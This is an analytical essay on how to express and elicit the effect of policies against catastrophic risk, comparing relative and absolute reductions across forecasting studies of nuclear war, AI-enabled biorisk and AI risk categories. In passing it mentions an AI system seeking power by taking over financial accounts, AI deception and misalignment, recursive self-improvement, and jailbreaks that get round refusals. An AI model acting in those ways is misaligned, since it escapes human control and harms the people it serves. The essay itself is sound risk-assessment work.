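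In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish objected to the "dignity" part but did not dispute the use of log odds as the unit. He accepted for the sake of argument that people should maximise the log odds of survival, but he found the proposed mindset demotivating and depressing, and doubted it would help him do so.

A more serious problem is that the expected benefit of a policy depends on how much it changes the probability of catastrophe, and one bit changes that probability by very different amounts at different baselines. One bit raises the chance of survival by 16.7 pp for someone who puts it at 50%, by 0.1 pp for someone who puts it at 0.1%, and by 0.06 pp for the sceptic whose baseline probability of catastrophe is 0.12%. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, where the curve relating bits to probability is steep.

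Averaging log odds can also lead to bad choices. Suppose a plan gives humanity a 10% chance of survival, while a gamble is equally likely to leave it with a 1% chance or a 30% chance. The gamble offers the better overall chance, 15.5%, but its average log odds are −3.9 bits, against −3.2 for the plan. Someone who maximised average log odds would therefore choose the plan, which is more likely to end in extinction. Taking the log odds of the overall probability avoids this mistake, because log odds and probability then rank the options identically. But for a forecaster who is unsure which world she is in, a policy's effect in bits is then no longer the average of its effects in each world. The policy that halved the odds of catastrophe at both 90% and 10% reduced the log odds by one bit in each world, but by only 0.37 bits for the forecaster who thought the two worlds equally likely.

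## What forecasting studies found about policy effects

Most evidence about how much an AI policy would reduce risk comes from forecasts. To find out whether people with different baseline risk estimates agree on the fraction a policy would remove, researchers have to ask them about the same policy and outcome, and report both the absolute and relative reductions. The study that comes closest to this is about nuclear war.

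### Six nuclear policies, judged by two groups

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed superforecasters and experts in nuclear weapons policy for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The experts had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. In spring 2024, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the probability that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. In a second survey that summer, 109 of the experts and 39 of the superforecasters estimated how various policies would change that probability. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation.

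Everyone judged the same six general policies. A secure communications network would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk in a crisis. In "failsafe reviews", each of those states would look for ways it might launch its weapons by accident or mistake. One treaty would ban nuclear tests, and another would end the production of uranium and plutonium for bombs. The American president would lose sole authority to order a launch. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would agree on how to assess the risks of AI models in nuclear command systems, and would suspend the uses they judged too dangerous.

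Williams and colleagues told participants to count only what each policy would itself cause. For example, participants were not supposed to lower their forecasts because a treaty between Russia and the United States would be evidence that relations had improved. This was the right instruction for measuring a policy's effect, though participants may not have followed it. The first survey had also asked how forecasts would change if participants knew that certain events would happen, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating those answers as causal effects.

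The participants seem to have given probabilities, from which the researchers calculated risk ratios. The published results include two more experts for the absolute reductions than for the ratios, because those two put the probability of catastrophe at zero, which makes the ratio undefined.

The table gives the median answers. Its last two columns are arithmetic on those medians: each divides the experts' reduction by the superforecasters'.

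| Policy | Experts: risk ratio | Experts: pp removed | Superforecasters: risk ratio | Superforecasters: pp removed | Gap in relative reductions (calculated) | Gap in absolute reductions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 1.7× | 8.5× |
| Failsafe reviews | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2× | 5× |
| Rules on AI in nuclear command | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 2.9× | 12.5× |
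| Test ban | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 2× | 5× |
| End of production for bombs | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 3× | 1× |
| End of president's sole authority | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 3.3× | 5× |
| All six together | 0.5 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.3 | 1.2× | 6.7× |

Together, the six policies would halve the risk according to the median expert and cut it by 42% according to the median superforecaster. In percentage points, the experts expected the bundle to remove 2 and the superforecasters only 0.3. Someone who saw only the percentage points might conclude that the superforecasters doubted the policies, when they mainly doubted that the catastrophe would happen. In base-10 logarithms, the fivefold gap in baselines is 0.70, while the gap in relative reductions is 0.08. (The sum falls slightly short of the 0.82 for the absolute reductions, because medians do not multiply.)

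The two groups agreed much less about individual policies. The median expert thought the rules on AI would remove 20% of the risk, and the median superforecaster 7%. That gap is 0.46 on a log scale, so about two-fifths of the disagreement over the AI rules is about how well they would work. Williams and colleagues also averaged each participant's risk ratios across five of the policies, leaving out the president's sole authority. On that measure, the median expert expected a typical policy to reduce the risk by 25% and the median superforecaster by 18%, a ratio of 1.4.

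The estimates for the bundle agree closely partly because a relative reduction cannot exceed 100%. If the lower of two estimates is 42%, the higher can be at most 2.4 times as large, whereas if the lower is 3%, the higher can be 33 times as large. Two groups that both think a package is powerful therefore have little room to disagree on this scale, whatever they think of its parts.

The groups also seem to have combined the policies differently. If the six policies worked independently, the fractions of risk they leave would multiply. Multiplying the experts' median risk ratios gives 0.35, a reduction of 65%, well above the 50% they expected from the bundle. Multiplying the superforecasters' ratios gives 0.64, a reduction of 36%, a little below the 42% they expected. So the experts apparently thought that several of the policies would prevent the same wars, while the superforecasters seem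 to have thought that the policies would slightly reinforce one another. This calculation is rough, since each median may come from a different person, but it suggests that the experts expected more from the individual policies but also more overlap between them, and that these two differences roughly cancelled out.

Answers varied more within each group than between the groups' medians. The next table shows the range of the middle half of the answers, with the calculated ratio of its upper end to its lower end in brackets.

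| Group | Unconditional forecast | Relative reduction from all six | Absolute reduction from all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1% to 18.5% (18.5×) | 31% to 80% (2.6×) | 0.18 to 5 pp (28×) |
| Superforecasters | 0.15% to 2.3% (15×) | 24% to 75% (3.1×) | 0.09 to 1.5 pp (17×) |

In both groups, people disagreed far more about how likely the catastrophe was than about what share of the risk the bundle would remove. The gap between removing 31% and 80% of the risk is still large for anyone deciding whether the policies are worthwhile. The spread is wider for single policies. The middle half of the experts' estimates for the crisis network ranged from 10% to 51% of the risk, a factor of five. In absolute terms, they ranged from 0.02 to 4.4 percentage points, a factor of 220.

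Many answers can't be placed on a log scale because they put the reduction in risk at zero or below. About 42% of the experts and 35% of the superforecasters thought that ending production for bombs would make no difference to the risk. Some forecasters (8% of the experts and 11% of the superforecasters) thought that removing the president's sole authority would increase the risk, because the United States would respond more slowly in a crisis and its deterrent would be less credible. A few experts thought that all six policies together would be destabilising enough to raise the risk. Anyone who thinks a policy could cause a war has no reason to expect it to change the risk by the same proportion at every baseline.

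Participants' views on how well policies work seem at least partly separate from their views on the baseline risk. Experts with more years in the field tended to expect smaller relative reductions, but their forecasts of catastrophe did not differ significantly from those of newer experts. Participants who thought nuclear deterrence was inherently fragile expected about the same average effect from the policies as those who thought it could be robust. The samples were small, so these comparisons could have missed real differences.

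The 5% and 1% are unconditional forecasts, which already allow for some chance of adoption, so the relative reductions measured from them are slightly too small. The median expert gave the crisis network a 15% chance of adoption. If an expert who gives it that chance thinks the network would cut their forecast by 25%, the reduction is 28% when measured from a forecast that assumes no adoption. For a superforecaster with the group's median answers, a 15% reduction becomes 16%. These corrections are approximate, since the question about adoption allowed three more years than the question about effects, but they are too small to change the comparison.

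The choice of participants and policies is a larger worry. Few participants came from Russia, China or the Koreas. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their list of policies leaned towards restraint, although some experts believe that stronger arsenals would deter war better. They also caution against using the results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because much of a policy's value probably comes from its effect on wars that kill far more than 10 million people.

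### Safeguards against the risk that AI adds

Forecasts about AI and epidemics can be used to compare a relative reduction with an excess-risk reduction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that large language models had reached various levels of skill in biology.

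The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. This estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments, and to 1.25% if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. In the influenza scenario, two safeguards together lowered the median estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%. AI companies would keep the inner workings of their most advanced models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. Major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

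The right baseline for judging the safeguards is the 1.25% risk without them, rather than the original 0.3% that the study calls a baseline. The safeguards remove 0.85 percentage points, which is 68% of the total risk and 89% of the 0.95 points that AI had added. The 68%, 89% and 0.95 figures are calculated from the medians. The 89% is consistent with the researchers' description of safeguards as able to come close to cancelling the rise in risk.

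The excess figure may slightly overstate the effect of the AI safeguards, because screening DNA orders would also stop some people who had no help from AI. If screening cut the original 0.3% risk to 0.2%, the remaining 0.4% risk would consist of 0.2 percentage points without AI's help and 0.2 with it. The safeguards would then have removed 79% of the excess.

The relative reduction depends on how much of the total risk the safeguards address, as it does for a policy that blocks one pathway. If safeguards removed 89% of the risk that AI adds, and nothing else, they would lower a total risk of 1.5% to 0.43%, a relative reduction of 72%. If AI had raised the total risk only to 0.5%, the same safeguards would lower it to 0.32%, a relative reduction of 36%.

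The length of the period affects the absolute reduction much more than the relative reduction. If an annual risk of 1.25% continued for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 11.8%. If the safeguards kept the annual risk at 0.4%, the chance would be 3.9%. The safeguards would therefore lower the risk by 7.9 percentage points over the decade, compared with 0.85 over one year, while the relative reduction would fall from 68% to 67%.

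These forecasts are conditional, but the experts assumed the same AI capability with and without the safeguards, which removes one likely source of bias. Other sources remain, such as what an effective screening law would imply about how competent governments are.

Most participants thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030, but a test in April 2025 found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. An expert who kept their original forecast for this scenario would have had to raise their annual forecast from 0.3% to about 1.5%, which would also have increased the number of percentage points that safeguards could remove. Some might instead decide that the test was a poor sign of danger and revise their forecast for the scenario.

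The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study gives only the experts' medians. It reports that the superforecasters gave similar answers about AI capabilities and that both groups expected mitigation to reduce the risk substantially. The two groups may have agreed about the proportional effect, but their estimates could also have differed as widely as the 7% and 20% in the nuclear study.

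### The same package applied to different risks

The comparisons so far concern different people's views of one risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) instead compared the effect of one loosely defined package across 24 kinds of AI risk. This is the survey of 272 experts that defines catastrophe broadly enough to include financial losses of over $100 billion. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Each expert spread their probability over five levels of severity for the risks in their own field, looking ahead to 2030.

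They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risk. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to address it. The first scenario is closer to a strict baseline than the unconditional forecasts in the nuclear study, because it explicitly rules out new policy.

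The table shows the mean probability of catastrophe for five kinds of risk. "Dangerous capabilities" includes AI systems' skill at deception, hacking and designing weapons. "Competitive dynamics" means races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. "Misalignment" means AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. The last two columns are calculated from the first two. The business-as-usual figure for misalignment is also calculated.

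| Kind of risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Absolute reduction (calculated) | Relative reduction (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 pp | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 pp | 43% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% | 7 pp | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 pp | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 pp | 58% |

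Mitigation reduces the probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities and from competitive dynamics by almost the same number of percentage points, but the proportional reduction is much larger for competitive dynamics. Someone choosing where to work by percentage points removed would be indifferent between the two. They would prefer competitive dynamics if they used the proportional reduction, and dangerous capabilities if they used the remaining probability of catastrophe, which is still 12% there.

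Saeri and colleagues found that the largest absolute reductions were in risks with high starting probabilities, and they offer three possible explanations. Experts may think those risks are easier to mitigate, mitigation may already be under way, or there may be more "mathematical headroom", since a risk that starts higher can fall further. They say they could not distinguish between these explanations with their study design.

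A constant relative reduction would produce the same pattern. A package that removed 45% of every risk would take 9.7 pp from a risk of 21.5% but only 4.5 pp from a risk of 10%. Competitive dynamics does not fit this explanation, because it has the lowest starting probability in the table and the largest reduction. The experts may have thought that races between developers were easier to control. But the means are uncertain. Under business as usual, the 95% intervals are 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics and 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities.

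The experts may also have imagined different policies, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, because the description of pragmatic mitigations was short. They kept it short because they feared that a figure such as a share of GDP would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. If one expert pictured voluntary testing by companies and expected a reduction of 20%, while another pictured an international treaty and expected 60%, they might still agree about what each measure would do. Because different groups of experts rated different risks, such differences could also affect comparisons between rows of the table.

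The relative reductions in the table are calculated from mean probabilities, so they mostly reflect the views of experts with high baselines. An expert who thinks mitigation would halve a risk from 40% to 20% affects the difference between the two means ten times as much as one who thinks it would halve a risk from 4% to 2%. Even if experts with low baselines expected mitigation to remove a very different share of the risk, these figures would barely change.

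### Effects on outcomes short of catastrophe

Forecasters may find it easier to judge whether a policy would prevent some dangerous development than whether it would prevent a catastrophe decades away. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports on a two-day workshop that tried the first kind of judgment. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran it with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on the risks of advanced AI. About 20 forecasters and subject experts took part, but only five or six answered a typical question, and Aldred warns against treating the median forecasts as authoritative.

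The workshop took place soon after the release of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model carry out a series of steps by calling itself repeatedly. One question was whether such systems would start to improve the programs that run them, a form of recursive self-improvement. The median probability was 90% without rules restricting models' access to their own interfaces and 67% with such rules. The probability was 60% if the United States adopted both these rules and a ban on the open release of models above a certain power, and 90% if it adopted only one or neither.

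The workshop's answers imply that the access rules reduce the probability by 23 percentage points, a relative reduction of 26%, and that the two policies together reduce it by 30 points, or 33%. The odds ratio for the access rules is 0.23, far below the risk ratio of 0.74, because the baseline is so high. For someone who thought self-improvement only 5% likely, holding the risk ratio constant would give 3.7% under the access rules, while holding the odds ratio constant would give 1.2%. The workshop's answers provide no basis for choosing between these two methods.

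The figures are conditional forecasts, so some of the 23 pp reduction attributed to the access rules may come from the ban on open release. Participants gave a 7% chance that the government would adopt the access rules by 2027 and a 5% chance that it would adopt both policies. About 71% of the scenarios with access rules would then also include the ban. For the average across all scenarios with access rules to be 67%, the probability with access rules alone would have to be about 84%, a reduction of only 6 pp. Medians from a handful of people cannot support such a precise calculation, but it illustrates how one policy can be credited with the effects of another that tends to accompany it.

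The workshop also gives an example of danger prompting policy. Participants gave a 30% chance that the United States would restrict the computing power used to train AI by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and a 10% chance otherwise. A moderate catastrophe was one serious enough to draw a public statement of concern from a senior official of a major nuclear power. Learning that such restrictions had passed would therefore triple the odds that there had been a catastrophe, which would bias upwards a forecast of the risk given restrictions.

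To estimate the policy's effect on catastrophe, an analyst also needs the probability of catastrophe if systems improve themselves and the probability if they do not. Suppose the access rules affect the risk of catastrophe only by making self-improvement less likely. If catastrophe cannot happen without self-improvement, the relative reduction in catastrophe is also 26%. If the risk without self-improvement is half the risk with it, the reduction falls to 12%. If self-improvement makes no difference to the risk, the rules do not reduce it. People who agree about the 90% and the 67% can therefore disagree about the policy's relative effect on catastrophe.

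A policy can worsen an intermediate outcome and still be expected to reduce risk overall. The participants expected limits on computing power to increase the number of companies near the frontier of AI, because the leaders could no longer pull ahead by using more of it. The limits raised their forecast probability of more than ten such companies in 2030 from 51% to 68%. That might make racing worse, but the group thought the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh the harm.

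The workshop's median probability for an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 was 2%. Its published results do not include an estimate of how much any of the policies would change that probability.

### How closely the relative estimates agree

None of these four studies estimates the effect of a named AI policy on the probability that AI kills a tenth of humanity or more. The rules on AI in nuclear command are a named policy, but participants judged them by their effect on nuclear war. The biological safeguards are also specific, but the outcome is an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, about 0.001% of the world's population. The Delphi study does not define the policies, and the Metaculus workshop covers only an earlier step between policy and catastrophe.

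The nuclear study is therefore the best evidence on agreement, and it supports the modest claim that experts and superforecasters differed less on relative reductions than on baseline risk. Their median baseline forecasts differed by a factor of five, while their relative reductions differed by a factor of between 1.2 and 3.3, depending on the policy. For most single policies, the experts expected at least twice the relative reduction that the superforecasters did. An analyst who applied one group's relative reduction to the other's baseline would often have been wrong by a factor of two or three.

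The more worried group in the nuclear study also expected the policies to remove a larger share of the risk, which widens the gap between the groups' expected reductions in percentage points. AI experts might show the opposite pattern, because fear of deceptive AI systems can lead someone both to estimate a higher baseline risk and to trust inspections less. Believing that nuclear deterrence is fragile, by contrast, doesn't imply that a better telephone line would fail.

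The baselines in the AI debate are also much further apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's baseline was 167 times the sceptical group's. Suppose the two groups disagreed about a policy's relative effect by a factor of 3.3, the widest gap in the nuclear study. The concerned group's absolute reduction would be about 550 times the sceptics' if the concerned group expected the larger relative effect, and about 50 times if the sceptics did.

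## Whether people answer consistently when the framing changes

The gaps between the two groups in the nuclear study appear to be calculated from pairs of probabilities that survey participants gave. Someone who thinks a policy would lower a risk from 4% to 3% should also say, if asked directly, that it would remove a quarter of the risk. If people often answer the direct question differently, some of the disagreement between groups may come from the survey's format.

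The people who read the results can be inconsistent too. A minister might be keener on a policy when told that it "removes a quarter of the risk" than when told that it "lowers the risk from 4% to 3%", although the effect is the same. This could happen even if every forecaster answered consistently, so researchers have to test forecasters and readers separately.

### Ways of asking for an effect

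An interviewer can ask for the probability of catastrophe with and without the policy, then calculate the effect from the two answers. She can also ask directly for the share of the risk the policy removes (or a multiplier such as 0.75), or for the number of percentage points it removes. Respondents can give a probability as a percentage, as "1 in X", or by picking from a list of ranges (bins).

Suppose the two experts in the opening example, who both believe the licensing scheme removes a quarter of the risk, answer honestly but round their numbers. The table shows the relative reduction a researcher would record or calculate from their answers.

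| Format | Worried expert (20% to 15%) | Sceptic (0.12% to 0.09%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two probabilities, in whole percentages | 25% | undefined (0% and 0%) |
| Two probabilities, on a scale that starts at 1% | 25% | 0% (1% and 1%) |
| Share of the risk removed | 25% | 25% |
| Whole percentage points removed | 25% (5 pp) | 0% (0 pp) |
| "1 in X", with X rounded to one digit and zeros | 29% (1 in 5, then 1 in 7) | 20% (1 in 800, then 1 in 1,000) |
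| Seven bins, each recorded at its midpoint | 0% or 58% | 0% |

Rounding distorts answers most when the baseline is low. Reducing a 1% risk by a quarter leaves 0.75%, which rounds back to 1%, so the policy seems to do nothing. A respondent who rounds to whole percentages and answers 4% without the policy and 3% with it could believe the relative reduction is anywhere from 0% to 44%. For answers of 20% and 15%, the range is 21% to 29%.

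One result from the nuclear study suggests that rounding did not hide many small effects. Participants evidently could use decimals, though many people round anyway. If rounding had hidden many small effects, the superforecasters should have reported no effect more often than the experts, because their lower forecasts left less room to express a small one. But they were less likely than the experts to report that the proposal to end production for bombs would have no effect.

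The bins in the table come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which reports a survey that asked people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Kestin and Soares recorded answers in the lowest bin, "under 5%", as 2.5%, which is about 21 times the sceptic's actual baseline. The worried expert's baseline of 20% falls on the boundary between two bins. If she chose 5–20% both with and without the scheme, the scheme would appear to have no effect, but if she chose 20–40% for the baseline, it would appear to remove 58% of the risk.

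Bins can also exaggerate a change of opinion. The median answer at the Harvard event rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it, but the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people who answered both times chose the same bin. Kestin and Soares used bins to make the survey easier for a general audience, and they note that moving one bin may mean a change of 5 percentage points near the ends of the scale or 20 in the middle. Such bins may be good enough for measuring whether a talk changed people's minds, but they are far too coarse for most estimates of a policy's effect.

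A continuous scale has its own problems. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), medical experts estimated probabilities for a model of oesophageal cancer by marking several of them on a horizontal line labelled 0, 0.5 and 1. The experts were uncomfortable with so few reference points and seemed to space their marks to look neat. On a line 10 centimetres long, the sceptic's two probabilities would be 0.03 millimetres apart.

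Asking the medical experts to picture 100 patients didn't work well either, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands and few of the experts could imagine that many patients with the right characteristics. The sceptic would have to picture more than 800 futures to expect a catastrophe in one of them.

Writing probabilities as "1 in X" makes small numbers easier to express but proportional changes harder to see. Removing a quarter of a risk multiplies X by 4/3, so the sceptic's 1 in 833 becomes 1 in 1,111. Someone who thinks in powers of ten might write "1 in 1,000" both times, or move to "1 in 10,000" and so claim a 90% reduction.

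### Multipliers without a baseline

Asking directly for the share of risk removed avoids most of these rounding problems, and the sceptic and the worried expert in the table give the same answer. But respondents can name a share without thinking about the baseline. Someone asked about an audit might picture it catching a quarter of careless developers and answer "a quarter" without considering dangers unrelated to carelessness. Asking for two probabilities at least makes respondents consider the total risk.

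Respondents asked how many percentage points a policy removes can name a number larger than their baseline. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.5% might say "1 point" because 1 seems like the smallest sensible number, and a researcher who didn't know the baseline would not notice the mistake.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of applying multipliers derived from individual people's baselines to a different baseline. The researchers interviewed experts about warning signs that would change their estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. One sign was developers having to disable an AI system that had sought power, for example by taking over financial accounts. Because the experts had considered different signs, the researchers converted their probabilities into multipliers to put everyone on one diagram.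 They then averaged the multipliers for each sign and applied the averages to the whole group's mean forecast of 17%.

An expert whose forecast is 1% can reasonably say that a sign would raise it tenfold, to 10%. The same multiplier applied to a 17% forecast gives 170%, and any multiplier above 5.9 would push that forecast past 100%. Averaging such a multiplier with smaller ones would hide the problem without fixing it. McCaslin and colleagues caution that the average multipliers sometimes give a very different impression from their main measure of how informative each sign is, which they calculated for each person before averaging.

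A policy that lowers the risk has a multiplier below 1, so it can never produce a probability above 100%. That makes a bad multiplier harder to notice. Researchers can still check one if the respondent has given an unconditional forecast and a probability that governments will adopt the policy. If q is the probability of adoption, m₁ the multiplier on the forecast if the policy is adopted, and m₀ the multiplier if it isn't, then

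q × m₁ + (1 − q) × m₀ = 1.

Suppose a respondent gives the policy a 20% chance of adoption and says that adoption would multiply their forecast by 0.75. Learning that the policy was not adopted should then multiply the forecast by 1.0625. If they say this news would leave the forecast unchanged, at least one of their answers is wrong. Many people would probably make this mistake, because they think of their present forecast as the forecast without the policy.

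### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect of format when it surveyed the public alongside its 2022 tournament. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the institute's research director about the survey. The respondents were college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, according to a post that the institute wrote with Bridget Williams. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from all causes and 2% from AI, between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts.

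In a follow-up survey, the institute gave people from the same sample about ten examples of known probabilities. They ranged from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to rare events such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from all causes fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

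The follow-up changed both the response format and the information people saw, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The examples may have taught people what small probabilities mean, but they may also have suggested that the right answer was near the rare end of the list. Karger reported that when the institute removed the rarest example in further work, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. He thought they might be badly calibrated, or might only have meant that the risk was very low.

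Neither set of answers looks like a considered estimate. A person who answers 2% may mean only that extinction is unlikely. Karger mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said on a *New York Times* podcast that she was an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI, then put the probability at about 15%. An answer of 1 in 30 million implies that AI is a third as likely to cause extinction by 2100 as a random newborn is to become president. It's hard to see what evidence would lead a member of the public to that conclusion.

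Examples can improve a forecast, at least when the right answer is known. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below 1 in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. One guess is weak evidence, and Karger said he did not know whether examples help on average. He also pointed out that deaths from stings have a measurable rate, whereas human extinction does not.

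The absolute reduction depends heavily on the format of the baseline question. A policy that removes a quarter of the risk removes 0.5 pp from a baseline of 2%, but only 1 chance in 120 million from a baseline of 1 in 30 million. This example assumes that the relative reduction is the same in both formats. The survey didn't ask about policies, so it provides no evidence that people would name the same fraction in both. Someone who thinks of AI extinction as a 2% risk might be more likely to picture a real danger that inspectors could reduce than someone who thinks of it as a 1 in 30 million risk.

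By September 2024, the institute had not repeated the comparison with superforecasters or experts. Both groups should be less sensitive to format, since superforecasters regularly work with probabilities and many AI experts already had a number in mind. But even a much smaller effect could matter. A 100-fold drop would take the superforecasters' median for AI extinction from 0.38% to about 1 in 26,000. Karger described a separate experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, a researcher who works with the institute, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of low-probability events. The experiment had forecasts from only a few hundred people at that point, and Karger was unsure whether the result would hold up.

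### Experts and the wording of a question

AI researchers also answer differently when the wording changes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Each participant who was asked about extinction received one of three similar questions. One asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control future advanced AI systems. The third was limited to the next 100 years.

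Extinction caused by loss of control over future AI cannot be more likely than extinction caused by future AI in any way. Yet the median estimate was 10% among the 661 people who answered the question about control, compared with 5% among the 1,321 who answered the broader question.

The means were much closer, at 19.4% and 16.2%. Most people answer such questions with round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The gap between the means is still about 2.6 standard errors if answers to both questions varied by similar amounts, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have taken the narrower question to mean how likely extinction would be if humans lost control. Because different people answered each version, the survey can't show that any individual was inconsistent.

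The way a policy is described can change respondents' baseline probability of catastrophe as well as their estimate of the policy's effect. If an interviewer first explains that a licensing scheme would stop developers from losing control of their systems, this reminds respondents of one way that catastrophe could happen. Their baselines may rise before they have considered the scheme.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an older survey, got inconsistent answers to two mathematically equivalent questions. It asked some AI researchers for the probability that an event would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years, and others for the year by which the event would have a 10%, 50% or 90% probability. Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve, but the choice of version affected the answers to every prediction question in the survey, as well as in pilot studies. To deal with this,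 the paper averaged the results of the two versions.

Averaging is a reasonable way to avoid favouring either format, but it can produce a number that nobody believes. If a respondent's probabilities imply that a policy removes 10% of the risk, but they say directly that it removes 40%, the average is 25%. Asking why the answers differ would be more useful. The respondent may have rounded the probabilities, or thought of only one kind of catastrophe when stating the share of risk removed.

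### How readers value the same effect

Medical studies have found that people tend to prefer a treatment when its benefit is stated in relative rather than absolute terms. In *The Framing Effect of Relative and Absolute Risk* (Malenka et al., 1993), patients were given a hypothetical choice between two equally effective drugs, and more of them chose the one whose benefit was described in relative terms. *A Meta-analysis of the Effects of Presenting Treatment Benefits in Different Formats* (Covey, 2007) found the same tendency across many experiments. So did *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl et al., 2011), a Cochrane review that covered health professionals as well as patients and other members of the public.

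These findings probably carry over to AI policy to some extent, since "25%" sounds larger than "5 points" whatever the subject. But preferring the relative description isn't always a mistake, because a reader who learns only that a policy removes a quarter of the risk has to guess the baseline. For AI catastrophe, a reasonable guess could be anywhere from far below 1% to above 50%. An experimenter has to give the baseline in every version to show that the wording causes the preference.

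People can also give too much weight to proportions even when they have all the relevant numbers. Baron (1997), in *Confusion of Relative and Absolute Risk in Valuation*, asked people how much they would pay for government medical insurance that covered various diseases. They would pay less when a disease had more incurable victims, even though the insurance would cure the same number of people. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, found that people valued saving a fixed number of refugees more in a small camp than in a large one. Psychologists call this tendency *proportion dominance*.

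Baron's incurable patients correspond to worlds where catastrophe happens whatever the policy. In the earlier example, when the worried expert came to expect more of these worlds, the licensing scheme's relative reduction halved, although the scheme still prevented catastrophe in as many worlds as before. A reader subject to proportion dominance would think the scheme had become half as valuable.

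The choice of measure can change what a study appears to have found. During the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% among AI experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters. The gap between the groups roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio fell only from 12 to 8. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) concluded that neither side materially changed the other's views. In the interview, Karger acknowledged the fall in percentage points but said that someone who cared only about the ratio would see little convergence.

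If everyone expected a policy to halve the risk, the gap between two people's probabilities would halve in percentage points, but the ratio between them would stay the same.

Reporting only the risk that remains can make a policy seem weak. Saeri and colleagues highlight that all 24 kinds of AI risk in their survey were more than 5% likely to produce a catastrophe even with pragmatic mitigations. That matters to anyone deciding whether the mitigations are enough, but it doesn't show how much they reduce the risk.

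### Dividing a budget between risks

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, tested framing in a task closer to policy. They asked Americans recruited online to divide an imaginary $100 million between projects against three independent threats to humanity's survival. The goal was to maximize the chance that none of the disasters would happen. Each participant got six problems from a set of 120.

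People do better at this task if they pay attention to proportional changes in the chance of survival. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another, so its chance of surviving both is 1.6%. Raising the 4% to 9% would increase the overall chance to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% would increase it to only 3.2%. The 5-point improvement is better than the 40-point one because it multiplies a chance of survival by 2.25 instead of 2.

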